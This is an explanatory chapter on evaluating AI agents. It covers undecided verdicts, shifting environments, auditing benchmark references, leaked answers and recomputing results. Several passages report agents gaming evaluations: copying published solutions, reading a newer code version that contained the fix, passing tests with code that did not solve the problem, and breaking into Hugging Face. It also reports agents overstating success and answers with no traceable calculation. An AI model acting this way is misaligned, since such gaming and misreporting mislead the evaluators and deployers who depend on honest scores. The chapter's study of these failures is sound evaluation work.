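AgentEval, Gao's system for assessing agents, uses a third value, for which "undecided" is a suitable name. The verdict on a run is

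- pass, if the evidence establishes every clause of the condition;
- fail, if the evidence establishes that the run violated at least one clause;
- undecided, if it establishes neither.

The rule treats passes and failures differently when evidence is missing. If the order records are unavailable and the ledger shows two refunds of $245, the verdict is fail, because nothing in those records could justify the second payment. If the ledger instead shows one correct refund, the verdict is undecided. AgentEval separately classifies a run as interrupted if it never finished, and as invalid if its evidence belongs to another run or another version of the task.

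Gao measured what happens without the third value, using 192 runs of the retail returns. The full evidence showed that 187 runs had completed the return and five had not. Gao then removed the required fields from copies of the evidence and graded the copies. The ordinary checker failed all 192 runs, so it was wrong about the 187 that had completed the return. A version that first checked whether the evidence was complete left all 192 undecided.

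Undecided runs complicate the score, because there is no longer a single success rate. If n₊ runs passed, n? are undecided and N is the number of completed runs with valid evidence, the rate lies between

n₊ / N and (n₊ + n?) / N.

In another test Gao hid the evidence for 96 of the 192 runs. Of the rest, 92 passed and four failed, so the pass rate could be anywhere from 47.9 to 97.9 per cent. The true rate was 97.4 per cent (187 out of 192). Dropping the undecided runs gives 92 out of 96, or 95.8 per cent. That estimate is close here, but it could be badly wrong if evidence goes missing for the same reason that runs fail, as when a crash stops the payment and also loses the log.

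The range is meaningful only if each undecided run really did succeed or fail. That was not the case when Gao withheld the trusted reply that determined the right document. The 30 completed runs in that part of the study were labelled as 23 passes, two fails and five undecided, and Gao gives the range of 76.7 to 93.3 per cent only to describe these labels. A second, separately written checker gave the same label to all 30 runs, but Gao had to correct it after seeing the results. The agreement also shows only that the two programs applied the same requirements, not that the requirements were right.

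Some of Gao's files held a score of zero for every undecided run as a placeholder, and anyone who averaged that column would have counted those runs as failures. Somebody also has to deal with undecided runs instead of letting them pile up, perhaps by repeating the query when the payment system returns or by repeating the run. In STAGE-Claw, a language model decides the outcome if the checking program crashes or can't read part of the snapshot. Liang and colleagues intend this only as a fallback, but "undecided" would be the better entry, because a model cannot supply a fact that the snapshot doesn't contain.

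### When the facts change during the run

In real work, the right answer may change during a run, unlike in the cases so far. Suppose an AI agent filling in an insurance form reads that a policy pays at most $800, but the company lowers the limit to $650 before the agent finishes. The grader needs to know which limit counts.

Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (2026), in *EnvOS*, build test environments that change in this way, and they settle the question by scoring the application's official records at the moment of the agent's decisive action, which they call the commit. For the insurance task the action is approving the claim, and the correct amount is

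approved = min(claimed − deductible, current limit),

where "current" means in force at approval. With a claim of $1,000 and a deductible of $100, the right amount is $650. An agent that relied on the limit it had read earlier would approve $800 and fail. If the company raised the limit to $700 the next day, $650 would still be correct.

They require the right final value, a single commit, no changes to other records, any follow-up steps the task demands, and a final report that matches what the agent did. A false claim in the report therefore counts as a failure even when the record is correct.

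The same work can pass or fail depending on the moment from which the grader takes the expected answer. In a clinic-booking task, the location of a session changed after the agent had seen it. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in none of 16 cases when it got no further information, in two when a reminder told it to check the original page, and in 15 when the confirmation page showed the new location. If the expected answer had come from the start of the run, the grader would have rewarded bookings based on the old location. In the insurance task, the same model succeeded in all ten cases without help. The two tasks differ in several ways, but Kadu and colleagues note that only the insurance instructions mentioned the policy in force at approval. If the grade depends on a particular moment, it is only fair to tell the agent which one. A failed booking in this experiment doesn't show that the agent ignored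 a change it knew about, because nobody had announced the change.

A changing environment can also malfunction, so Kadu and colleagues decided whether each run was valid before looking at its outcome. For a run to be valid, the agent must have received the old value before the change, the change must have happened exactly once, and the model must have received any promised information. If the model's provider had an outage, they replaced the run. If the agent used up its allowed actions, they counted the run as a failure. When the change never triggered, they replaced the run in the clinic task but counted it as a failure in the insurer task. Either rule is defensible if it is written down before the first run, as both of theirs were. The validity checks detected 25 of 39 corrupted records from an external generator, while simple log checks detected four.

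The refund owed depends on the facts when the agent issues the payment, so a restocking fee that the shop introduces an hour later doesn't make $245 wrong. But the grader has to wait to read the ledger until the payment has settled and a second one would have had time to appear.

A grader can break when a website it relies on changes unexpectedly. Some OSWorld tasks used live websites, and their graders checked for specific elements in a page's code. By the time Zhu and colleagues examined the benchmark, site redesigns had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in its Chrome section, which lowered the leading open-source agent's score on that section by 28 percentage points. Using a frozen copy of each site would have prevented this.

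## Choosing, auditing and protecting the reference

The condition for order 4471 requires a refund of $245. If that figure came from an old price list and the customer paid $254, every agent that refunds the right amount will fail. The grader can't detect the error because it checks only against the reference. A benchmark's good reputation is little protection. In 2026, auditors found faults in a large part of three of the best-known benchmarks in mathematics and programming.

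### Six kinds of reference

| Reference | Independent of the agent if | Cost | Delay | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System of record | The agent cannot edit the entries that give the expected value | Low | Minutes to days, until entries settle | A late or mistaken entry |
| Official statistics and registers | The agent does not file the entry itself | Low | Weeks to years | A later revision, or a definition that differs from the task's |
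| Expert answer key | No similar model wrote it, and the agent has not seen it | High | None once it exists | A wrong answer or an ambiguous question |
| Test suite | The agent can neither read nor edit the tests | Low if copied from a project, high if written for the task | Seconds to hours | Tests that are too strict or too weak |
| Reference program | The agent's program does not share its code | Moderate | Seconds to hours | A bug, or inputs that do not bring out differences |
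| Later event | The agent made its forecast first and cannot influence the event | Low | Days to years | A question that does not fit what happened |

A system of record changes constantly, so the evaluator should save the query, the time and a copy of the entries returned. The shop's ledger may show a refund that the customer's bank statement doesn't. The ledger shows that the shop issued the refund, and the statement shows whether the money arrived, so the evaluator should specify in advance which of these the task requires. If the two records should agree by now but don't, the verdict is undecided until someone finds out why.

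Statistical offices publish early figures for measures such as economic growth and revise them as more data come in, sometimes years later. An answer key based on such a figure has to name the office, the table and the release date. When two offices disagree, they have often measured different things. A survey may count people as unemployed if they are looking for work, while a benefits register counts people who receive payments. The evaluator should use the definition the task describes. If the task fits both, the evaluator should accept both answers or rewrite the task, rather than average the two figures into a number that neither office published.

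Expert answer keys take the most work to produce. FrontierMath is a benchmark of original, mostly private mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a specialist several hours and the hardest take days. Each entry in a key needs a version number, a date and the reasoning behind the answer. If two experts disagree, they can then find the step where their reasoning differs. A vote is a poor substitute, because two experts can easily make the same mistake.

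SWE-bench and its successors give the agent a past bug report or feature request from a software project, along with the old code, and grade its work by running the tests that came with the original developers' change. To keep the version from changing, the evaluator saves the tests together with the project and every library they load, usually as a container image. It is unfair to fail an agent for following instructions that the tests contradict. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) resolved such conflicts by correcting the instructions when those were wrong and discarding the task when the tests were wrong. They didn't loosen any tests, on the grounds that doing so changes what the benchmark measures.

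A reference program computes the right output for any input, so the evaluator can try thousands of inputs. The evaluator should save these inputs along with the program's source code and libraries. The inputs have to reveal errors. Zhu and colleagues mention relu, a function that returns zero for every negative number, so a program that always returns zero will match it if every test input is negative. They found that inadequate inputs inflated scores on KernelBench, a benchmark of code for graphics processors, by 31 percentage points. If two reference programs disagree on an input, someone has to work out the correct output by hand from the specification.

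Grading forecasts against later events is the best protection against leaked answers, because an agent cannot look up something that hasn't happened yet. The evaluator must store each forecast before the event, and the question must name a deadline, the source that decides the outcome, and a substitute in case that source stops publishing. If two sources report different results, the named one counts. If the question turns out not to fit what happened, the evaluator should cancel it for every agent. The evaluator also has to wait for many events, because one event says little about an agent's skill. Even when a forecast of 70 per cent is well judged, the event fails to happen three times in ten. Questions about past events avoid the wait, but the agent may already know the answers.

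### How a reference stops being independent

The simplest way for an agent to corrupt the reference is to edit its source. A refund agent often has permission to change order records. Suppose it mistakenly changes the price of order 4471 to $24.50 and then refunds that amount. A grader that reads the price after the run will calculate the expected refund from the agent's error and pass the refund. The evaluator should therefore copy the price before the run starts. The grader should also read the records with its own read-only credentials, which the agent never receives. This keeps the agent from using the grader's access, but the copy is still necessary because the agent can change records through its own tools.

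A key also loses its independence if a model similar to the agent wrote it. Suppose a model writes the answers to 1,000 questions and gets 100 of them wrong. An agent built on the same model gives the right answer to the other 900 and repeats 80 of the mistakes, so it scores 98 per cent. An agent that answers every question correctly scores only 90 per cent, because the key favours agents that make the same mistakes as the model that wrote it. A second source is useful if its mistakes are different. Those of a person working from first principles or a program that calculates the answer would be, but another model from the same company might repeat the first model's mistakes.

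The third way is for the reference and the agent's work to copy the same earlier error. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an informal audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks from that benchmark, describes a case from a project called flipt, whose developers had written an "is not one of" comparison that behaved exactly like "is one of". Their tests required the wrong result. They later fixed the mistake, but the benchmark had taken the earlier tests, so a correct program fails and one that repeats the error passes. Running the developers' own solution against the tests would not have revealed the problem, because both contain the error. Working through one case by hand would have revealed it, since 3 is not in the list 5, 3.14159, 4 and "is not one of" should therefore be true.

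Two sources count as two only if they got the fact in different ways. If two websites give the same population for a country and both took it from one United Nations table, the evaluator has one source. The evaluator can check for this by tracing each figure back to whoever measured it.

### What auditors found in three respected benchmarks

In May 2026 Epoch AI announced, in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. People then checked the problems, and on 12 June Epoch released a second version with 135 problems corrected and 12 removed, together 42 per cent of the original 350. Epoch was auditing its own benchmark, and because it has made only 12 problems public, outsiders can't repeat most of the work. OpenAI, which paid for the benchmark's development, has exclusive access to a subset of the problems.

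Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which reproduces Epoch's announcements, reports that scores rose after the correction and the ranking of models stayed broadly similar. This is plausible if most of the errors were wrong answer keys, which would have caused correct answers from every model to be marked wrong. A faulty key can therefore distort scores more than it distorts the comparison between models.

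SWE-bench Verified had already been through one careful check. OpenAI created it in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks and keeping 500. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported on a second review, of the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and another team checked every fault they reported. At least 59.4 per cent of the 138 tasks had serious faults:

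- In 35.5 per cent, the tests demanded details of the solution that the description never mentioned, such as the name of a new function.
- In 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for additional features. One description covered a single bug, but the original developers had fixed three at once and the tests checked all three.
- The remaining 5.1 per cent had other problems.

The 59.4 per cent applies only to the 138 tasks audited, though readers often apply it to the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16 per cent of the 500, and the audit did not cover the other 362. Because OpenAI chose tasks that its model tended to fail, the audit was well suited to finding false fails but poorly suited to finding false passes. Aggarwal and Hu, whose audit comes next, cite evidence of false passes from SWE-ABS, in which stronger tests rejected about 20 per cent of the solutions that the original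 tests had accepted from the top 30 submissions, and all 30 changed rank.

In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) of Purdue University provide an outside check on the false fails. They had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol read each task's description and tests and judge whether every reasonable correct solution would pass. They flagged a task as too strict only if both models judged it so. On tasks held out for validation, this method flagged 89 per cent of those that human auditors had found too strict and 4 per cent of those known to be fine. Across the whole benchmark, it flagged 117 of 500 tasks (23 per cent). The top 30 submissions solved 31 per cent of the flagged tasks on average, against 88 per cent of the rest.

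The 4 per cent is probably too favourable. A task counted as known to be fine only if all three original annotators had approved its tests and at least nine in ten of the top submissions had solved it, so the validation contained few borderline cases. The two models also agreed less on the full benchmark than on the validation tasks, scoring 0.61 compared with 0.82 on a scale that corrects for chance and on which 1 is perfect agreement.

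Aggarwal and Hu therefore checked the flags more directly. They had Opus 5.5 loosen the strict tests and then regraded 2,186 failed solutions to the flagged tasks, of which 61 per cent now passed. When they made the model loosen the tests of unflagged tasks in the same way, 29 per cent passed. The difference supports the flags, but some of the 61 per cent may be wrong solutions that passed only because the tests were weaker. The study's estimate that strict tests lowered the scores of the top submissions by up to 12 percentage points may be too high for the same reason.

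When OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks. It withdrew that advice in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken. An automated filter had selected 286 suspicious tasks. Investigator agents examined them and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five engineers judged each one. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark from its coding index in June, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

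Others have since made their own counts. Dan and colleagues revised the benchmark for its maker, Scale AI. *SWEPatchTest* (2026), a study of automatically generated tests, used a language model to score the quality of the existing tests, then reviewed the results by hand.

| Who counted | What they counted | Tasks out of 731 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, agents with a researcher | Broken tasks among the 286 selected | 200 (27%) |
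| OpenAI, five engineers per task | Broken tasks among the 286 selected | 249 (34%) |
| Aggarwal and Hu | Tests that are too strict | 258 (35%) |
| *SWEPatchTest* | Tasks below its quality threshold | 270 (37%) |
| Dan and colleagues | Tasks repaired or removed | 480 (66%) |

The last figure is less alarming than it looks, because in 223 of the 480 tasks the only specific change was to grading files, for instance to run fewer irrelevant tests. Without those, the count is 257, or 35 per cent, which is close to the others. But the auditors were looking for different faults, and similar totals don't prove that they objected to the same tasks. OpenAI's figures are also probably too low, since any faulty task that its filter missed never reached a reviewer.

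The auditors' interests differ too. OpenAI sells models that this benchmark measures, so it benefits if people blame low scores on the tasks. Scale AI benefits if people keep using its benchmark. Neither has any obvious reason to invent faults that others could check in a public dataset, and the Purdue researchers, who have no evident stake, found a similar number.

A model can still pass some broken tasks. The best score at the time of OpenAI's audit was 80.3 per cent, so if 30 per cent of the tasks were broken, the model with that score must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some broken tasks had tests too weak to detect an incomplete solution. On others, the model may have guessed what a strict test required, or remembered it from training.

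Claude Opus 5 scores 99.4 per cent on the 642 tasks that remain after Scale AI's revision. Some caution about the exact ranking is reasonable, because Dan and colleagues looked for faulty tasks by examining the failures of Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. That part of the audit could have missed a fault that affected only another company's model. They also had people review the whole set before release, which reduces the risk but may not remove it.

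### How to audit a reference

A team with a few hundred tasks can do a smaller version of the same thing. It should start with a random sample, because only a random sample shows how common errors are. If reviewers find 20 faulty tasks among 100, the true share probably lies between 13 and 29 per cent. If they find none among n tasks, the highest error rate p still compatible with that result at the usual 95 per cent level is given by

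(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n,

or about 3 per cent for a sample of 100. The team should also examine suspicious tasks. Zhu and colleagues recommend looking at easy tasks that agents keep failing, which may be impossible, and at cases where agents succeed only on difficult tasks, which may contain shortcuts. This second sample will find more errors per hour, but its error rate says nothing about the remaining tasks.

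Two reviewers then work on each task without seeing each other's opinions or any agent's result. For an answer key, they solve the problem before seeing the stored answer. For a test suite, they list what the tests require, check each requirement against the instructions, and ask whether a correct solution could fail or a wrong one pass. Showing reviewers the original solution as well, as OpenAI did in its review of SWE-bench Pro, might lead them to regard it as the only correct one. Showing the solution seems to matter little when the reviewers are language models. In Aggarwal and Hu's study, it changed 5 of 138 flags, and repeating the run changed 6.

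A third person settles the disagreements and records which line of the test or step of the reasoning is wrong. Automated flags also need human review. Dan and colleagues had 23 engineers examine 200 flagged tasks, and the engineers found the flag mistaken on 45. Of those 45 tasks, 26 had been flagged because their instructions supposedly gave away the solution. The review took 404 hours, or about two hours per task.

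Corrections can introduce new errors, so they need testing. Dan and colleagues tested corrected instructions by having a second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor its solution, solve the task from the new text. They kept the correction only if the result passed the hidden tests. Finally, they checked the whole set by running the reference solution and an empty submission on every task. The reference solution passed all 642 tasks, and the empty submission failed all of them.

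The corrected reference should get a new version number, a date and a list of changes, and the old version should stay available, as Epoch AI has done with FrontierMath. Changes to the test conditions should also get a new version number. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists a new version for a tenfold increase in the amount of text a model may process, which can affect a score as much as a corrected answer.

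Old results then need rescoring. If only the key or the tests changed, the evaluator can regrade the saved submissions. If the instructions changed, the agents have to run again, because the old submissions responded to different instructions. In one SWE-bench Pro task, agents had to report an application's name. The instructions led them to report "Sample.app", but the test expected "Sample", so regrading the old submissions would have failed them again. Once the instructions mentioned removing the ending, all five systems tried on the task solved it, which no earlier run had done.

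Rescoring should include every model still on the leaderboard. If only new models are scored with the corrected key, they will seem to have improved even if they haven't. If an old model can no longer be run, its scores belong in a separate table labeled with the old version number.

### Why hidden data must stay hidden

Even a fully correct answer key is useless if the agent can read it. In a late 2025 report, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, defined cheating in terms of what the evaluator meant to measure. If an agent gets past a task in a way that defeats that purpose, the score is invalid, whether or not the agent broke a stated rule or could have known the method wasn't allowed. Such scores also make comparisons unfair, because a model that cheats can outscore one that does the task as intended.

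CAISI searched the records of its own earlier evaluations with a language model and had people confirm each successful case. In Cybench, a set of 40 computer-security puzzles, GPT-5 had solved puzzles by finding published solutions online three times, and o3 had done so once. On 498 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, o3 had twice read a newer version of the code that contained the fix. CAISI had also accidentally left one puzzle's answer in a configuration file, where agents found it. CAISI warns that its search may have missed cases.

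The report covers weak graders as well as leaked answers. On five of the 498 SWE-bench tasks, o4-mini passed the tests with code that clearly didn't solve the problem.

These numbers are small, but they come from older models. When Dan and colleagues gave a newer model internet access, it copied the original developers' solution word for word on 351 of the SWE-bench Pro tasks it solved. With the code-hosting site GitHub blocked, it still solved only 237 of those tasks. Another revision of the same benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro Verified, also cut off access to leaked solutions. According to Dan and colleagues, 186 of one model's passes then became failures, and 15 of its failures became passes.

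Hugging Face hosts many benchmarks, and CAISI cites a Scale AI finding that blocking the site lowered models' scores by about 15 per cent. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so an evaluator can't assume that answers on another company's servers are out of agents' reach.

A copied answer in the transcript doesn't prove that the agent needed it. In the 237 successes that held up, the model had copied the solutions but could also solve the tasks without them. An evaluator wants to know whether the success depended on the answer. Luo and Peng (2026), in *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory*, call this *success provenance* and test it by having each agent answer the same question under three conditions. In the first, the agent has only the information that the benchmark intends. In the second, one of the documents it can find also contains the correct answer. In the third, the same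 document contains a wrong answer of the same type and similar length.

The study used 135 questions that require combining facts from Wikipedia and tested each with four ways for the agent to obtain documents, which gave 540 results per model and condition.

| Model | No answer supplied | Correct answer supplied | Wrong answer supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.0% | 70.9% | 45.0% |
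| Qwen2.5-14B | 67.0% | 83.9% | 60.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 72.0% | 83.3% | 64.3% |

Let Y be 1 if the agent succeeds and 0 otherwise, with G for the correct answer, S for the wrong one and C for none. The main measure is

Δ = E[Y(G) − Y(S)],

which lies between 19.1 and 25.9 percentage points for the three models. An extra document might help or distract an agent whatever it contains, and comparing two documents that differ only in the answer removes that effect. But the measure also includes the harm done by the wrong answer, which pulled every model 7 to 8 points below its unaided score. The benefit of the correct answer alone, E[Y(G) − Y(C)], is 11.3 to 18.0 points.

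The leaked answers also hid a difference between models. The larger Qwen model beat the smaller by 5.0 points without them but trailed by 0.6 points with them, a gap too small to show that the order had reversed. A buyer comparing the models on the scores with leaked answers would have seen no reason to pay for the larger one.

Luo and Peng also split the answer across two documents, neither of which was enough alone. Having the correct answer rather than the wrong one still raised success by 11.8 points for Llama and 14.6 for the larger Qwen model. A simple detector looked for a single document that contained both the words of the question and the agent's answer. It had worked well when one document held the answer, but when the answer was split, its AUROC fell below 0.5, which is worse than guessing. Searching transcripts for a page containing the answer can therefore miss cases where an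 agent pieced the answer together.

The experiment used small, old models and questions from a single benchmark, and the researchers planted the answers themselves, so it doesn't show how often agents find leaked answers in practice. A simpler way to check a suspected leak is to block the source, rerun the same tasks and compare the scores. It is better still to keep the answers out of the agent's environment from the start. For example, the setup described in Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* has no network access and omits the part of each project's history that contains the fix.

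None of this helps if the model learned the answers in training. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original fix or exact wording from some SWE-bench Verified tasks. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them required a setting called "edit_only", which the description didn't explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, the model recalled roughly which release of the software had introduced the setting. Passing a test that requires something the description doesn't mention is therefore a sign that the model saw the answer in training, but a weak one, because an agent can sometimes guess a conventional name. The surest remedy is to use tasks whose answers didn't exist when the model was trained, such as newly written problems or forecasts of future events.

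## Recomputing the result from the work itself

A sound reference is useful only if the evaluator compares it with a result recomputed from the submission, rather than one taken from the agent's report.

### The procedure

1. Stop the agent and any program it left running, so that no file changes during copying.
2. Copy the submission out of the sandbox and record a hash of every file. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents that changes if the contents change.
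3. Start a clean environment from a fixed image, which is a saved copy of an operating system with its software already installed.
4. Run the check. This may mean running the submitted program or scoring the outputs it saved.
5. Compare the result with the reference.
6. Store the submission, the image, the exact commands, the raw output and the verdict, and keep the attempts that crashed.

The clean environment matters because agents install software and change settings as they work. A program may run in the agent's sandbox only because of a library that the agent installed and never listed. If the task asked for a program that other people can use, that omission is a fault, and the instructions should mention the requirement to list libraries. A clean environment doesn't stop submitted code from interfering with its own test, so the grader needs separate protection.

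The evaluator also has to pin, or at least write down, whatever could change the result between two runs:

- the exact version of every library;
- a hash of every data file;
- the random seed, which is the number that starts a program's random choices;
- the type and number of processors, if the task measures speed.

Rerunning a database query a month later doesn't count as recomputation, because the database will have changed. *When Agent Metrics Measure Different Things* (2026), an audit of one AI system's performance figures, treats the later result as a new extract and supplies a stored copy of the original data for recomputation. It also warns that a hash can show that a file is unchanged but not that its data are accurate.

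Hardware can matter for reasons other than speed, because some software won't install on some processors. In *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding et al., 2026), four agents each tried to reproduce one result from each of 100 machine-learning papers. On the papers that came with code, data and a trained model, one agent failed eight times to install the software, five of them because some packages had no version for the processors in the researchers' cluster.

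Evaluators often lack the materials they need to recompute a result. According to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI research systems, 83 per cent of the systems release their code, but only 38 per cent release their seeds and run records. Outsiders can therefore read the code of most systems but often can't use it to reproduce the reported numbers.

### An agent reports 91 per cent accuracy

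Suppose an agent has to write a program that recognises complaints among a shop's messages. The evaluator gives the agent some labelled messages to learn from and another 1,000 without labels. The agent saves a prediction for each of the 1,000 and reports an accuracy of 91 per cent. The evaluator compares the predictions with the hidden labels and finds that 840 (84 per cent) are correct.

Checking the report's arithmetic would not have caught this, because the reported 455 correct answers out of 500 do give 0.91. The agent had tested its program on 500 messages that it had also used for training, so the program had already learned their labels. Every number in the report is correct, but was measured on the wrong messages. If the agent had made up the 455, the arithmetic would still have been correct and the recount would still have given 840.

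The evaluator should match predictions to labels by message number, not by their order in the file. Otherwise a good program could score poorly because its file was sorted.

Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position*, want conferences to check research papers in a similar way. Authors would submit their result files and evaluation code, and a reviewer would recalculate the scores. In a small trial with five reviewers, this took about five minutes for a short script and 45 to 60 minutes for a long one. They concede that authors could forge the result files. Hidden labels make forgery much harder, since nobody can reliably produce the right predictions without knowing the answers. But the file could still come from a program other than the submitted one, and the evaluator has to run the submitted program to rule that out.

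Recomputing results can also raise an agent's score. Salunkhe and colleagues had a language model, Claude Sonnet 5, audit every run from its logs and recalculate scores from the saved outputs when the logs were inconclusive. The agents reported 128 successful reproductions in total, but the auditor found 73. MiniMax-M2.7 reported 43 and the auditor found 10, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash reported only 19 and the auditor found 27. The auditor also makes mistakes. Its agreement with human graders on which runs had succeeded was 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement.

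### How close is close enough

Counting the same 1,000 predictions again must give exactly 840, so this comparison needs no tolerance. Training the program again can give a different result. Hicsonmez and colleagues list several sources of variation, including the program's random starting values and operations that finish in a different order each time. Fixing the random seed removes only some of these sources.

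Wang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *ReproBridge*, set the tolerance from experience. Five people ran each experiment separately. Let x̄ be the mean of their five results and s the standard deviation. A new result y is compatible if |y − x̄| ≤ r, where

r = max(2.776 · s · √(1 + 1/5), 0.01 · |x̄|).

The factor 2.776 comes from Student's t distribution. With it, the interval should contain about 95 per cent of new results from the same procedure, if the results are roughly normally distributed. The second term allows a difference of 1 per cent even if all five runs agree exactly.

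Suppose the evaluator trains the complaints program five times and gets accuracies of 83.1, 83.7, 84.0, 84.6 and 84.6 per cent. The mean is 84.0 and s is 0.64, so r is 1.9. Results between 82.1 and 85.9 are compatible, so random variation in training doesn't explain the reported 91. Wang and colleagues also reject results that are too good, because they want to know whether somebody ran the same experiment. If a task only asks for at least 90 per cent, the evaluator doesn't need an upper limit.

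Repetition can't correct a systematic mistake. Wang and colleagues write a measurement as

Y = μ + D + ε,

where μ is the expected result of the experiment as specified, D is the shift caused by doing something else, and ε is random variation. Averaging many runs shrinks ε and leaves D as it was. Five runs on the wrong data file will agree nicely on the wrong number.

The tolerance can also be too wide. For 328 of the 1,029 results that people had reproduced, the highest and lowest of the five runs differed by more than 10 per cent of the published figure. Quite poor attempts will fall within an interval built from such runs. More reference runs narrow the interval, which extends about 3.0 standard deviations either way with five runs and 2.1 with twenty.

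In 76 of Salunkhe and colleagues' 400 runs, the agent followed the right method but missed the published number by more than the tolerance. The researchers had no reference runs on their own machines, so they could not tell whether the agent, the random seed or the hardware was responsible. These runs are better described as "undecided" than as "fail".

### Re-running the grader, the submission or the agent

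People use "re-run" for several different things, which can disagree without anyone having made a mistake.

| What runs again | What happens in the complaints example | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| The grader | It counts the saved predictions again and finds 840 correct | Whether the recorded verdict follows from the saved work |
| The submission | The saved program labels the 1,000 messages again and gets about 840 right | Whether this program produces the claimed result |
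| The agent | It writes a new program, which might get 790 right or 920 | How often the agent succeeds at this task |

Re-running the agent can't confirm an old verdict. If an agent paid a refund correctly on Monday and fails at the same task on Tuesday, Monday's refund was still correct. Re-running the grader on Monday's work doesn't show whether the agent would succeed again. *XScientist* (2026), a system for keeping records of automated research, has commands that check saved results against their hashes. According to its documentation, repeating the full computation is a separate job that also requires the original software.

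Re-running the grader is usually quick and inexpensive enough to do for every run. The other two can require days of computing or paying to use the model again, so most evaluators will have to choose a sample of runs.

### What the Trust Layer study found

Sediqin and colleagues, who work at the company Centific, combined re-runs of the grader and of the agent in what they call a trust layer. It leaves the benchmark's score alone and applies four checks to it:

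- *Grade.* The task's own grader runs again on the saved output.
- *Source of the answer.* A program traces each credited value to a command the agent ran or a file it read. A pass fails this check if the agent wrote the value down without calculating it, or copied it from the instructions when the task required a calculation.
- *Claim.* The agent's closing message must not claim success if the second grading shows failure.
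- *Repeatability.* The agent does the task five times, and its scores must all stay in one band (pass, partial or fail).

A language model, GPT-5.5, helps check sources and claims, and its findings count against an agent only if they get two out of three votes. The grade and repeatability checks rely almost entirely on fixed rules.

Besides the 108 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, the study covers 66 tasks from Terminal-Bench, with runs by five agents from the public leaderboard. On tasks whose graders could run offline, regrading turned 36 of 102 recorded passes on Agents' Last Exam into failures, some with a score of zero. On Terminal-Bench, it turned 16 of 172 passes into failures.

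These numbers are worrying, but they don't show that the agents' work was bad. Each grader gave the same verdict all five times it was run on the same output, so something other than erratic grading must explain the difference between the first grading and the second. The first grading may have been wrong, or the saved copy may have lacked a file that the original had. Either way, the surviving evidence doesn't support the recorded pass.

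The figures for all four checks together cover fewer passes on Agents' Last Exam, because only 50 of its tasks had repeated runs from every agent.

| | Agents' Last Exam | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded passes | 84 | 180 |
| Failed when the grader ran again | 23 | 16 |
| Grader could not run again, or gave no clear result | 11 | 8 |
| Changed band when the agent ran again | 20 | 68 |
| Cleared both the grade and repeatability checks | 34 | 90 |
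| Cleared all four checks | 19 (22.6%) | 76 (42.2%) |

The 95 per cent intervals for the last row are 15.0 to 32.6 per cent and 35.2 to 49.5 per cent. Some passes failed both the grade and the repeatability check, so the rows overlap.

The last row combines two different problems, so it isn't the share of passes that were correct. A pass that fails regrading may be a wrong verdict. A pass that fails only repetition may be a correct verdict on an agent that can't do the task reliably, which was the main problem on Terminal-Bench. A company deciding whether to deploy an agent should care about both problems, but someone checking whether one particular job got done needs only the grade to be correct.

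Some passes were bound to fail when repeated, since lucky runs are more likely to pass than unlucky ones. For the same reason, some recorded failures improved. On Agents' Last Exam the two effects nearly cancelled, and the average change over all tasks was at most 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. A benchmark's average score can therefore be about right even when many of the individual passes would fail if repeated.

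The check on sources showed large differences between agents. One of Claude Opus 5's 22 passes had no traceable calculation, compared with 10 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 21. People reviewed every such finding for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.6 by hand, including those on failed runs, and upheld all 63. The check probably misses many cases, though. When Sediqin and colleagues planted answers in clean runs, it flagged 36 of the 38 that had no source but only 2 of the 45 that a program had written.

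The study has other weaknesses:

- With 13 to 20 passes per agent on Agents' Last Exam, it can't rank the agents.
- It counts a pass as untrusted if nobody could run the grader again. Without the tasks whose graders can't run offline, the share on Agents' Last Exam rises to 25.7 per cent.
- The repeatability results are themselves unstable. In one set of repeats, 25.3 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4.6's 87 tasks changed band. In another, on 50 of the same tasks, 46.0 per cent did.
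- The repeatability check only asks whether the five repeats agree with one another. One pass by Gemini 3.6 Flash counted as trusted even though all five repeats scored zero.
- The researchers did not control the settings of the Terminal-Bench runs, which came from other people's submissions.

None of this changes the main result much. Three newer agents, including Claude Opus 5.5, kept only 10 of their 49 passes on Agents' Last Exam.

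### When the equipment fails

Repeated runs measure the agent only if the infrastructure works. Sediqin and colleagues excluded runs in which the account had run out of credit, the sandbox had crashed or the agent had made no tool calls. These are reasonable signs of an infrastructure failure, but they don't prove one. An agent can crash its own sandbox by using up the memory, so the evaluator should check the host's log for what happened just before the crash.

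| What the host's log shows | What to do |
|---|---|
| The model's provider had an outage, or the account ran out of credit | Replace the run |
| The sandbox did not start, or started in the wrong state | Replace the run |
| The agent used up its permitted time or actions | Grade what it left behind |
| The agent's own command used up the memory | Grade what it left behind |
| The grader crashed after the agent had finished | Keep the submission and grade it again |

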